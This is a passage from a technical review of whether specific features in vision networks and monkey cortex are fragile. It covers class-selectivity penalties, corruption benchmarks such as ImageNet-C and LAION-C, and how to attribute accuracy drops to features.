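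Redundant inputs can make a feature less fragile. Suppose ten inputs all measure the same thing and the feature responds to their average. A typical disturbance displaces three of them by one tuning width, which shifts the average by only 0.3 of a width. The response stays at about 0.96 of its maximum, compared with 0.61 for a feature that relies on one displaced input. A tester can therefore infer little about a feature's fragility from its number of inputs without also knowing how much they overlap.

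Normalization can remove the disturbance before it reaches the feature. If it completely cancels a drop in contrast, a feature with a hundred inputs is as robust to that drop as one with two. But a flanker adds to the normalization divisor, so it can push all of the inputs away from their preferred values together.

Most networks don't have Gaussian units. In a ReLU unit, a higher threshold makes the unit more like an AND. If ten inputs each supply 1, a unit with a threshold of 9 responds with 1, and drops to 0 if any input fails. A unit with a threshold of 2 responds with 8, and drops only to 7 after the same failure. The first unit needs all ten inputs, while the second needs any three. Both have ten inputs, but only the first is fragile, for the same reason as the high-threshold unit in the contrast example.

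### Sharp tuning along every dimension

Zhivago and Arun accept that selectivity and tolerance are negatively correlated but dispute the name "trade-off". They propose that each neuron has a characteristic sharpness of tuning. A sharply tuned neuron's response changes a lot with any change in the picture, whether the change turns a camel into a cat or only makes the camel smaller. In their view, high selectivity and low tolerance both result from this sharpness, so the cortex does not give up tolerance to gain selectivity.

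Zhivago and Arun tested 99 neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex with eight white silhouettes. They also blended pairs of silhouettes in small steps and changed every silhouette's size, position and orientation. Neurons that responded to fewer silhouettes also tended to be more sharply tuned along the blends (correlation 0.90). In a further 28 neurons, those that responded to fewer shapes also tended to respond to fewer textures (correlation 0.68). These correlations are hard to explain if sharpness depends only on the particular features a neuron prefers. But Zhivago and Arun acknowledge that an earlier experiment with curvature and the proportions of rectangles found no clear correlation of this kind.

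The correlations between sparseness and absolute tolerance were much stronger than in 2007, between −0.77 and −0.85, partly because of background activity. On Zhivago and Arun's tolerance index, a neuron that responds with 10 at its best size and 0 at its worst scores 0. Adding a constant background of 10 changes the responses to 20 and 10 and raises the score to 0.67. The same background lowers sparseness, so neurons with more background activity look both less selective and more tolerant. After Zhivago and Arun subtracted the background activity, the correlations weakened but were still substantial, between −0.46 and −0.66.

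Their data do not clearly separate the two readings. A soft AND with a small $\sigma$ is also sharply tuned along every dimension, so it predicts most of what they found. The readings differ more in their predictions about features that are very selective among objects but insensitive to position. If sharpness is one fixed property of a feature, such features should be rare. If the soft AND is only one of several mechanisms, pooling should be able to produce them.

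The results for relative tolerance challenge the trade-off more strongly. Zhivago and Arun measured it by correlating each neuron's responses to the eight silhouettes across sizes, positions and orientations. More selective neurons had higher relative tolerance. Sparseness correlated with relative tolerance at 0.55 for size, 0.39 for position and 0.33 for orientation. After the researchers allowed for the noisier preferences of broadly tuned neurons, these correlations fell to 0.31, 0.26 and 0.23 but remained significant.

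Some of this advantage may come from using correlation as the measure. Suppose a broadly tuned neuron responds to four shapes with 10, 9, 8 and 7, and a shift changes these to 9, 10, 7 and 8. The correlation is only 0.6. If a selective neuron's responses go from 10, 0, 0 and 0 to 9, 1, 0 and 1, they have also changed by no more than 1 per shape, but the correlation is 0.99. Correcting for noise between presentations doesn't remove this effect. It would be safer to say that the shape a selective neuron responds to most strongly tends to stay the same.

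This seems to conflict with the 2007 finding that selective neurons reversed their preferences more often when the object moved. The different ranges of movement probably explain this. Zhivago and Arun moved shapes 3° long by at most 4.5°, whereas Zoccolan and colleagues moved objects of about 2° by up to 12°, far enough that many selective neurons stopped responding. Zhivago and Arun did not test changes in contrast or clutter, so the positive correlations may not hold for those.

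### Recognition from preserved order

If selective neurons respond less strongly but keep their order of preference, it matters whether recognition depends on response size or on that order. To test this, Li and colleagues recorded 68 inferotemporal neurons while monkeys viewed a star, a triangle and a cross, alone or together, in three positions. They then trained linear classifiers to detect whether a given shape was present from the neurons' combined responses.

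Adding other shapes reduced the neurons' responses to their preferred shape by a median of 36%. The classifiers were still almost as accurate when some scenes contained two or three shapes (68.9%) as they were for single shapes (69.1%), where guessing gives 50%. Neurons that were more sensitive to clutter didn't contribute systematically less to the classifiers' output. The accuracy is modest, but Li and colleagues estimate that it would exceed 80% with several hundred neurons.

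Li and colleagues then simulated populations of neurons that combined their responses to individual objects in different ways. On a stricter task, accuracy was 75% when neurons kept the larger response, 76% when they added the responses, 73% when they divided the sum by a normalizing term, and 67% when they averaged the responses. These rules have very different effects on the size of a response, but none of them reverses a neuron's preference between two targets when the same flanker is added to both. Accuracy dropped substantially only when the response to a group bore no systematic relation to the responses to its members. Li and colleagues base their view that the order of a neuron's preferences matters more than the size of its responses on these results.

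In nearly all the simulations, every neuron was equally selective for objects, so the results don't show whether more selective neurons preserve order better. The researchers also trained their classifiers on every position and arrangement that they later tested, which let the classifiers adjust to those changes. The fixed readout of a finished network would not have had that chance if its training images seldom weakened a feature in this way.

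### Specificity and tolerance in trained networks

Jacob and colleagues ran the test most similar to the monkey experiments. They showed VGG-16 the silhouettes and textures from Zhivago and Arun's study and measured the sparseness of each unit's responses. In every layer, units that responded to few silhouettes also responded to few of the blends. Sparseness for shapes correlated with sparseness for textures only in the later layers. So some units in this network also seem to be more selective in general than others.

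The same network with random weights showed an equal or stronger effect, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the architecture. ReLU is a likely explanation. A unit whose weighted inputs usually add up to slightly less than zero will respond rarely, whatever the pictures show, while one whose inputs usually add up to much more than zero will respond to nearly everything. Each unit would then have a characteristic sparseness before it had learned anything. The result fits the intrinsic reading, but it suggests that sharpness may be a side effect of thresholds more than a principle of good coding. It also concerns silhouettes, blends and textures, and Jacob and colleagues did not relate a unit's sparseness to its tolerance of position shifts, contrast changes or clutter.

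Tripp measured how selective units were in AlexNet and VGG-16, and how well units in the same layers tolerated changes in position, size, occlusion and clutter, but did not examine whether the units that responded most rarely were also the least tolerant. Using 806 object pictures from an earlier monkey study, he found that a few units responded extremely rarely, which raised the units' average selectivity above that of the monkey neurons. For several of the tolerance tests, he kept only units that responded above a set level to the test objects, which would tend to exclude the rarely responding ones. Pospisil and colleagues' position test similarly left out units that responded to very few shapes.

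*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) shows that specificity and some kinds of tolerance can occur together. In eight versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, Janini and Cichy picked out units that responded more to faces than to objects and scenes, and units that responded more to scenes than to faces and objects. They then tested these units on two new sets of pictures, one in colour on white and one in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. In the last stage of every network, the face units as a group still responded most to faces, and the scene units to scenes.

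Units that Janini and Cichy chose in the same way from earlier stages, or from an untrained ResNet-50, didn't keep their preferences. This is evidence against a strict rule that specific units must be fragile, and it fits the idea that training builds tolerance into them. But the results are averages over groups of units, and the study didn't compare them with less selective units in the same stage. It also measures a form of relative tolerance, whether a preference for a category survives, so the units could have lost half of their response and still counted as tolerant.

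None of these network studies compares each unit's specificity with its tolerance to position shifts, contrast changes and clutter. In an SAE, a high encoder threshold makes a feature more specific and also makes it stop activating sooner as its object fades, so SAE features could show a trade-off between specificity and tolerance that is absent from the activations the SAE was trained on.

### A test that would decide it

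The experiment is clearly feasible because a tester can show a network as many pictures as necessary. It should compare features within one layer, for the reason given at the start. The tester measures sparseness on one set of photographs and both absolute and relative tolerance on another.

The specific and unspecific features being compared also need to respond about equally strongly to the unaltered photographs and depend on areas of about the same size. A feature that barely responds to the unaltered photographs will seem fragile whatever its specificity. Dividing each feature's responses by its highest response over a large image set puts the features on a common scale. All channels of a convolutional layer can in principle draw on equally large receptive fields, but some depend mainly on the centre. Covering small squares of the picture with grey, one at a time, shows which parts affect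 the response.

The table shows the absolute tolerance each account predicts for the more specific features in such a matched set, compared with the less specific ones.

| Account | Position shift | Contrast change | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distinctive combination guarantees tolerance | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Soft AND alone | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Soft AND with pooling over positions | About equal | Lower | Lower |
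| Soft AND after normalization of the whole picture | Lower | About equal | Lower |

The intrinsic reading makes the same predictions as the soft AND alone, so testing it also requires measuring how sharply each feature's response changes as one object is blended into another. If equally sharp features are equally tolerant regardless of their sparseness, then the term "trade-off" just describes sharp tuning.

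The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels. If most of them qualify, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.04, compared with about 0.10 for 94 neurons, so a correlation of −0.3 would be easy to distinguish from zero. The usual controls, an untrained network and simulated features of equal tolerance, would show how much of the correlation appears without a learned trade-off.

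A correlation still wouldn't show that specificity causes fragility. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) changes class selectivity through training, but that alters the whole network at once. A tester could instead change a single unit by lowering its threshold in steps or removing its inputs one by one, then measure its sparseness and tolerance again after each step, while everything below the unit stays the same. If the soft AND is right, the unit should start responding to more kinds of object and also keep more of its response when the dog moves, the contrast drops or a bicycle is added to the image.

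## What happens when a network is trained to be less class-selective

A high threshold can make a unit both specific and fragile, so specificity may not cause the fragility, even if the most specific units in a layer lose the most response when a picture loses contrast. Testing whether it does requires changing how selective the units are and measuring how robustness changes.

### Deleting selective units

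The simplest intervention is to remove units from a trained network. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* removes one unit at a time from the two 4,096-unit layers that follow the convolutions in AlexNet and VGG-19. It measures the change in cross-entropy, a loss that is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answers.

In the earlier of the two layers, deleting a selective unit tended to do less harm than deleting an unselective one. The correlation between class selectivity and harm was −0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in VGG-19, and the correlations for sparseness were similar. In the later layer, the correlations were close to −0.1. Deleting some selective units improved the network slightly. Deleting them typically raised the loss on their own class but lowered it on the other classes. When the researchers deleted many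 units at once, networks left with a mixture of selective and unselective units did better than networks left with only one kind.

A unit that responds mainly to one class in a thousand can change few answers, so its average effect is expected to be small. The researchers also used unaltered test images and picked the five that the network recognised best in each class, so the study measures usefulness on easy images rather than robustness.

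As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, deletion has a deeper limitation because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit. If several units do the same job, deleting any one of them has little effect, even if the job is essential. Deletion also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

### A penalty on class selectivity

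Leavitt and Morcos instead changed what the network was trained to do. They added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

The sum is the cross-entropy, in which $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$. The term $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. The output layer is excluded because it has to be class-selective.

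Training minimises the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. At $\alpha=-2$, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.7 to the loss, while a mean of 0.12 adds only 0.24. At $\alpha=0$, the network trains as usual.

A network could satisfy this penalty without changing what it detects. Adding a constant to every response lowers the index, just as it lowers sparseness. If a unit's mean response is 10 for its best class and 2 for the rest, adding 10 to both lowers the index from 0.67 to 0.25. The network could also move its class information from single units to directions in activation space, which the index doesn't measure.

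To test whether the penalty had only rotated or offset the networks' responses, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks with canonical correlation analysis, a similarity measure that ignores both changes. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from one another, at every penalty strength except the weakest in one network, so the penalty had done more than rotate or offset the responses. Leavitt and Morcos also searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed almost the same. Those layers may therefore still contain a weighted sum that is highly selective for dogs, for example, even when no single unit is.

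Reducing selectivity did little or no harm to accuracy on unaltered images, and sometimes improved it. The main test used ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50, and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. At $\alpha=-1$, mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. At $\alpha=-3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. The smaller ResNet-20, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Even small rewards for selectivity lowered accuracy, and at $\alpha=5$ the accuracy of ResNet-18 was only about 25%.

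### Accuracy on degraded images

*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, by the same two researchers, applies the method to robustness against image corruption. The test images were degraded in 15 ways for Tiny ImageNet and 19 for CIFAR-10, each at five strengths. The researchers trained 20 ResNet-18 networks at each value of $\alpha$, starting from different random weights. Mean accuracy over all degraded images rose from 13.5% without the selectivity penalty to 17% at $\alpha=-2$, the best setting. Rewarding selectivity made no difference when the reward was weak and lowered accuracy when it was strong.

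The other networks gave similar results. The last column counts the kinds of degradation on which lower selectivity improved accuracy.

| Network | Training images | Networks per setting | Kinds improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 14 of 15 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 14 of 19 |

Since the penalty also raises accuracy on clean images, the networks might simply have become better overall. The earlier clean-image figures suggest that this accounts for little of the gain. If accuracy on degraded images had grown only in proportion to the best clean result, it would have gone from 13.5% to about 14%. The researchers made a similar correction by dividing each network's accuracy on degraded images by its accuracy on clean ones, and the advantage of low selectivity remained in all three networks. (The ratio becomes unreliable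 for the most selective networks, because their clean accuracy is already much closer to chance.)

The number of kinds that improve differs more between versions of the paper than the averages do. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), an earlier workshop version, reports gains in plain accuracy on all 19 kinds for ResNet-20, while the later paper reports gains on 14. After the correction for clean accuracy, the workshop version reports gains on 12 of 15 kinds for ResNet-18 and 15 of 19 for ResNet-20.

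At 17% accuracy, the network still misclassifies five out of six degraded images. Some of these errors may be due to the test itself, because the degraded Tiny ImageNet images were made from different photographs of the same 200 classes rather than from the usual test images. The researchers warn that these photographs may differ systematically from the training images, in which case the figures understate the networks' robustness. Comparing accuracy across values of $\alpha$ is more informative than looking at the absolute level, since every network was tested on the same images.

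### Low contrast

Low contrast is one of the 15 kinds of degradation on which ResNet-18 improved, and the only one that matches a nuisance transformation covered so far. The thresholds described in the section on contrast may explain the improvement. Suppose every image of a unit's best class gives it a drive of 10 and every other image gives it a drive of 5.

| Threshold | Class selectivity index | Share of response to best class kept at half contrast |
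|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 44% |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 1 reduces the class-selectivity index, and therefore the penalty, and also makes the unit more tolerant of reduced contrast. If training lowered thresholds in the networks, the contrast result supports the threshold explanation more than a general link between specificity and fragility. Lower thresholds would not obviously explain why noise and blur also became less harmful.

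This is still a guess, because the study reports how often networks recognised faded pictures, not how much fading weakened each unit's response. Comparing contrast-response curves would show whether the units themselves became more robust, as it would for the networks retrained on faded pictures. If they didn't, the gain may come from spreading the evidence for a class over more units.

### AugMix and the direction of cause

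The researchers also tested whether making a network more robust lowers its selectivity. They trained networks with AugMix, which shows the network random mixtures of altered copies of each image, and mean selectivity fell about as much as it does with $\alpha$ between −0.1 and −0.2. They conclude that selectivity and robustness causally affect each other.

The evidence is weaker in this direction. AugMix changes the images, the loss and everything the network learns from them, so it could increase robustness and lower selectivity through separate mechanisms. It also lowered selectivity much less than $\alpha=-2$ does, so lower selectivity is unlikely to be the main reason AugMix works.

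### The opposite effect on adversarial robustness

The more selective networks withstood adversarial attacks better. The researchers used one attack that changes all the pixels in a single step and another that takes many small steps. Both follow the network's gradients (the rates at which its loss changes with each pixel). When the changes were very small, the networks ranked by their accuracy on unaltered images. When the changes were larger, accuracy rose with selectivity in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and somewhat less regularly in ResNet-20.

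Some networks appear robust only because their gradients are a poor guide for building attacks. To check for this, the researchers made adversarial images with ordinary networks and tested the other networks on them. The highly selective networks were still more robust to strong attacks, so poor gradients can't fully explain the result. Training networks on adversarial images also raised their selectivity, once the researchers excluded units that had stopped responding.

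Spreading evidence over many units can help against ordinary degradation but not against an attacker. Suppose the evidence for "dog" is the average response of 100 units, and a change to the picture shifts each response by 1. If the shifts go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the average moves by about $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. An attacker who can push all the units the same way moves the average by 1, as much as if the evidence came from a single unit.

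Two measurements may help explain why selective networks resist attack better. The first is how strongly each unit's response changes with small changes to the pixels. In less selective networks, these sensitivities were larger on average and varied less from image to image and from unit to unit. In highly selective networks, a unit might be easy to disturb on some images and hard to disturb on others, making the network harder to attack.

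The other measurement is dimensionality, the number of independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a layer's activations. In the first nine layers of ResNet-18, less selective networks had higher dimensionality, and the changes in activation caused by altering an image also spread over more directions. The spread was much larger for adversarial images than for ordinary degradation. The researchers conclude that low selectivity gives an attacker a larger surface to attack.

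Dimensionality alone can't explain both results, because ordinary degradation also causes a more widely spread disturbance in the less selective networks, yet they handle it better. The researchers add that an attack targets the directions that matter for the answer, while ordinary degradation often misses them. This is plausible, but sensitivity and dimensionality both changed with $\alpha$, and no experiment varied either while holding selectivity fixed. Their role is therefore as uncertain as that of specificity in a correlation across units.

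The gain also doesn't extend to ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that people selected because classifiers get them wrong. Accuracy on it was about the same at every value of $\alpha$.

### Larger networks and sparse autoencoders

Leavitt and Morcos say that using their penalty with large numbers of classes is an open problem. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) applied the penalty to ResNet-50 on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They penalised only the first three of the network's four main blocks, at a very high strength ($\alpha=-20$).

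Networks penalized for selectivity from the start of training were clearly less accurate, but those penalized only after the first pass through the data, or after any of the next few, were almost as accurate as ordinary networks. Without a penalty, selectivity in these three blocks rose sharply during the first pass and dropped over the next two or three. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the early and middle layers are mostly left over from a brief stage when the network needs them. In the last block, selectivity stayed high, and deleting the most selective units there did more harm than deleting units at random.

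These results are for accuracy on unaltered images, so they don't replicate the gain in corruption robustness. They do show how to attempt a replication, by starting the penalty after the first pass. Batch size could complicate the attempt. The ordinary networks in this study trained on 256 images at a time. If the penalty used the same batches, most of the classes in a batch had only one image, and a unit's "mean response to a class" was usually its response to a single picture. The penalty would then have acted on something closer to sparseness than to class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet-18 batches had about 20 images per class.

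The result most relevant to SAE features seems to contradict theirs. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features with more "monosemantic" ones, whose strongest responses go mostly to images of one class. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels on 100 ImageNet classes, then trained a linear classifier on its output. In one monosemantic version, they inserted an SAE between the network and the classifier. In the other, they trained the network from the start to give only nonnegative outputs, which also makes its features sparser and more class-consistent. All three versions were about equally accurate on clean images. When the test images had noise added, both monosemantic versions were more accurate than the ordinary one, and their lead grew with the noise.

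Both findings can be right because the interventions differ. The penalty acts on every convolutional layer, while the SAE leaves the network's own units unchanged and recodes only the output, so its gain can't come from more robust units. A likely source is the rule that keeps only the $k$ largest entries, which discards the many small responses that noise adds. Zhang and colleagues' most striking figures come from a different problem, where 90% of the classifier's training labels were wrong. Accuracy was then 34.4% with ordinary features, 45.9% with the SAE and 48.1% with nonnegative training. Wrong labels affect the classifier's training but not the features, so these figures don't show whether a feature tolerates a change in the image.

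### Why class selectivity can't stand in for specificity

A curve detector can be very specific and still be useful for many classes, because mugs, dogs and bicycles all have curves. Class selectivity and sparseness can therefore give opposite results, as they do for these two invented units in a network with 200 equally common classes.

| Unit | Class selectivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| Responds with 10 to the 2% of images in every class that show a certain curve, and with 0 to the rest | 0 | 0.98 |
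| Responds with 6 to every image of one breed of dog, and with 2 to everything else | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The penalty would act on the dog unit and not on the curve unit, although the curve unit is far more specific. Class selectivity and specificity also differ in real networks. Leavitt and Morcos found that at $\alpha=0.7$, where the reward for class selectivity was strong enough to lower accuracy, most units still responded to at least 80% of the images. Specific units would be silent on most images, so the networks had become more class-selective without most of their units becoming specific.

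Small convolutional networks recognise degraded images better when training discourages units that favour one class, but the experiments do not establish that specific features are fragile. Networks trained this way may rely more on features that many classes share, and those features could be just as specific as the ones they replaced.

The evidence about single features is also indirect. In the study's only measurement of how easily units are disturbed, units in the less selective networks were more sensitive to small pixel changes on average, even though those networks were more robust to corruption. That comparison has a weakness, because a unit with larger responses will have larger sensitivities even if it loses the same share of its response. None of the tests isolated a position shift or a flanker, so they don't address two of the three nuisance transformations.

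A closer test would replace class selectivity with the sparseness index in the loss. The index needs no labels, so the number of classes would no longer matter, and the penalty would apply to the curve unit and any other unit that responds to few pictures. Researchers would still have to check for constant offsets and then measure how much of each unit's response remains when the object moves, loses contrast or appears beside another object.

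## Linking feature changes to robustness benchmark scores

Leavitt and Morcos tested their networks on small versions of ImageNet-C, a collection of altered photographs that was for years the standard measure of corruption robustness. Such a benchmark records only a network's answers. To use its score as evidence about a feature, researchers need to know which image changes went into the score and how much the feature contributed to the errors.

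### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which alters the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each alteration has five levels of severity, and researchers are not supposed to train on any of them.

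Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score for each one is a comparison with AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate (the share of wrong answers) on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

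For contrast, AlexNet's error rate averages 85.3% over the five severities. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 71%, so its own error rate averages about 0.71 × 85.3, or 61%. Part of that advantage has nothing to do with contrast, because ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). The relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error first:

$$\frac{60.6-23.9}{85.3-43.5}=\frac{36.7}{41.8}\approx 0.88.$$

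Low contrast raises ResNet-50's error rate by about 37 percentage points and AlexNet's by about 42. The published ratio, from unrounded error rates, is 89%. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the networks of those years had become more accurate on both clean and corrupted images but hardly more robust.

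The software package YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the code for the contrast corruption, which fades each photograph towards its own average colour. The five severities leave 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the original contrast. The version for 32-pixel images is much milder, leaving 75% to 15%, so "contrast" scores for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks come from different tests.

Contrast is only one of 15 terms in the average. If ResNet-50 tolerated fading perfectly and kept its clean error rate of 23.9% at every severity, its corruption error for contrast would fall from 71% to 28%, but its mCE would fall only from 76.7% to about 73.8%. Replacing ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121 lowers the mCE slightly more, to 73.4%, but that drop isn't evidence about contrast in particular. The true benefit of contrast tolerance might be somewhat larger, because fog also fades the picture. In the same code,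 fog shrinks a typical photograph's own pixel values to about 40% at the mildest severity and 25% at the strongest, then adds a bright, patchy cloud. Still, the contrast column, preferably read one severity at a time, is a better measure of contrast tolerance than the mCE.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

ImageNet-P, from the same paper, measures whether a network's prediction stays the same while an image changes slightly. It includes ten kinds of change, each shown in sequences of more than 30 frames. In the translation sequences, the image slides from right to left by one pixel per frame.

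The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which a network's prediction changes. If the prediction changes three times in 31 frames, which make 30 neighbouring pairs, the flip probability is 10%. The flip rate is the network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's. For translation, AlexNet's flip probability is 11.01% and ResNet-50's flip rate is 44%, so ResNet-50's prediction changes on about 4.8% of one-pixel steps, or roughly three times in 60 pixels.

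This test is a version of the fine sweep described in the section on position. A run of about 30 pixels covers nearly one full period of VGG-16's 32-pixel grid, so the test is well suited to detecting aliasing. It can't show whether a network still recognises a dog after the dog has moved across the frame.

The flip rate also counts changes of answer, not errors. A network that labels a dog "mug" in every frame never flips. One that switches from "dog" to "fox" halfway through and keeps that label flips once, although half its answers are wrong. Another that labels the dog "fox" in three isolated frames flips six times but is wrong only three times. Aliasing tends to produce isolated errors, while a feature that gradually weakens is more likely to produce a single switch. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the sequence of answers rather than the flip rate alone.

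The two benchmarks can rank the same networks differently.

| Network | Clean error (%) | Contrast corruption error (%) | Relative contrast error (%) | Translation flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 80 | 98 | 41 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 74 | 89 | 45 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 78 | 87 | 63 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 71 | 89 | 44 |

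VGG-19 without batch normalization has the most stable predictions under translation, but it loses almost as much accuracy at low contrast as AlexNet does. The version with batch normalization does better on contrast and slightly worse on translation. A network's score on one transformation is evidently a poor guide to its score on another, though these networks are all from the 2010s.

### LAION-C and current scores

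Models have since learned from billions of web images, including many that are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how these models handle unfamiliar changes. They searched LAION-400M, a web collection of captioned images, and easily found pictures that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. The models they tested also had similar scores on ImageNet-C, with average accuracy near or above 60%.

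This objection matters less for testing a feature than for ranking models. If a dog feature keeps responding at 10% contrast, it tolerates low contrast whether or not the network was trained on faded dogs. The objection does apply if someone takes a good ImageNet-C score as a sign that the feature will also tolerate untested changes.

LAION-C replaces the old corruptions with six artificial ones that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, one redraws it in short vertical lines, and one displaces strips of it and shifts their colours. A "luminance checkerboard" makes the tiles of a 14 × 14 grid alternately lighter and darker. The last two cover the photograph with geometric shapes or with "stickers", small squares cut from other photographs. Each corruption has five severities, as before, but the benchmark uses only 16 broad classes, such as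 dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the same test. Random guessing would therefore give 6.25% accuracy.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the severities. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers, and the ViT-L started from CLIP.

| Model or viewer | All six distortions | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
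| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | 57.8 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| Best human viewer | 55.2 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average human viewer | 47.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

The best models beat the best of the 19 human viewers, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so they are a baseline rather than a measure of current systems. The figures for shapes and stickers also need some caution, because the paper's main results give one model 64% on shapes, while its breakdown by severity implies about 12% for the same model before any extra training.

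Shapes and stickers mostly test occlusion, although they resemble clutter tests. They hide over 60% of the object at the mildest severity and more than 90% at the strongest. Li, Klein and colleagues found that some models still answered correctly when almost none of the object was visible, probably by using the remaining background. If the picture shows a dog on a lawn, for example, the dog feature may be inactive while the model relies on a lawn feature. A model can therefore score high on stickers even if its dog feature is very fragile.

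### Which change each benchmark isolates

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C has no translations, rotations or occlusions. ImageNet-C's elastic distortion moves parts of the picture but also bends them. The table compares all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Position shift | Contrast change | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
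| ImageNet-C | Not isolated | Yes, from 40% down to 5% | No added objects |
| ImageNet-P | Yes, one pixel per frame | No, only brightness | No added objects |
| LAION-C | Not isolated | No, brightness changes tile by tile | Only together with heavy occlusion |

None of them places a bicycle beside a dog without covering the dog. The background swaps described in the section on clutter come closer. For position, Michaeli and Soudry provide a more recent measure, which is accuracy at the worst of 169 shifts. Neither varies the object's size, whose effect Tripp measured separately in single units. For a claim about one feature and one nuisance transformation, it is usually quicker to build the test pictures than to infer the answer from a general score.

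### Equal scores through different features

EVA-G and EVA02-L differ by less than one percentage point overall, but EVA-G leads by 13 points on stickers. EVA02-L makes up most of that gap on the displaced strips, scoring 78.2% to EVA-G's 70.8%. Averaging over distortions hides these differences. Even on a single distortion, two networks may reach the same average accuracy by getting different pictures right.

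Error consistency measures the second kind of difference. Let $p_o$ be the share of pictures that two networks both get right or both get wrong, and let $p_e$ be the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Two networks that are each right on 60% of the pictures would agree on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of them by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. If they get exactly the same pictures wrong, $\kappa$ is 1. Between people and the models in the LAION-C study, $\kappa$ never exceeded about 0.45, even for models that were as accurate as people.

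Accuracy can also stay the same while the evidence behind the answers weakens. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 13 models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. The study applied 19 corruptions at five severities to 849 questions and recorded the probability each model gave to every option. One measure is the gap between a model's confidence in its answer and a score of 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 90% has a gap of 0.1. If blur lowers this to 40% and every other option remains below 40%, the answer is unchanged but the gap grows to 0.6.

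Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making these probabilities less reliable, because some wrong answers became right with little support. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers vary under corruption, so their figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They also measured only outputs. A drop from 90% to 40% could come from a weaker dog feature, a stronger fox feature or a readout that combines them differently. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking inside the network.

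### Attributing a drop to particular features

The tester starts with pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered, and records every feature's response to both. The last layer before the class scores is the easiest place to begin, because the readout there is just a weighted sum. If feature $k$ responds with $h_k$ to the clean picture and $h'_k$ to the altered one, and its weight for the correct class is $w_k$, the change in that class's score is exactly

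$$\Delta=\sum_k w_k\,(h'_k-h_k).$$

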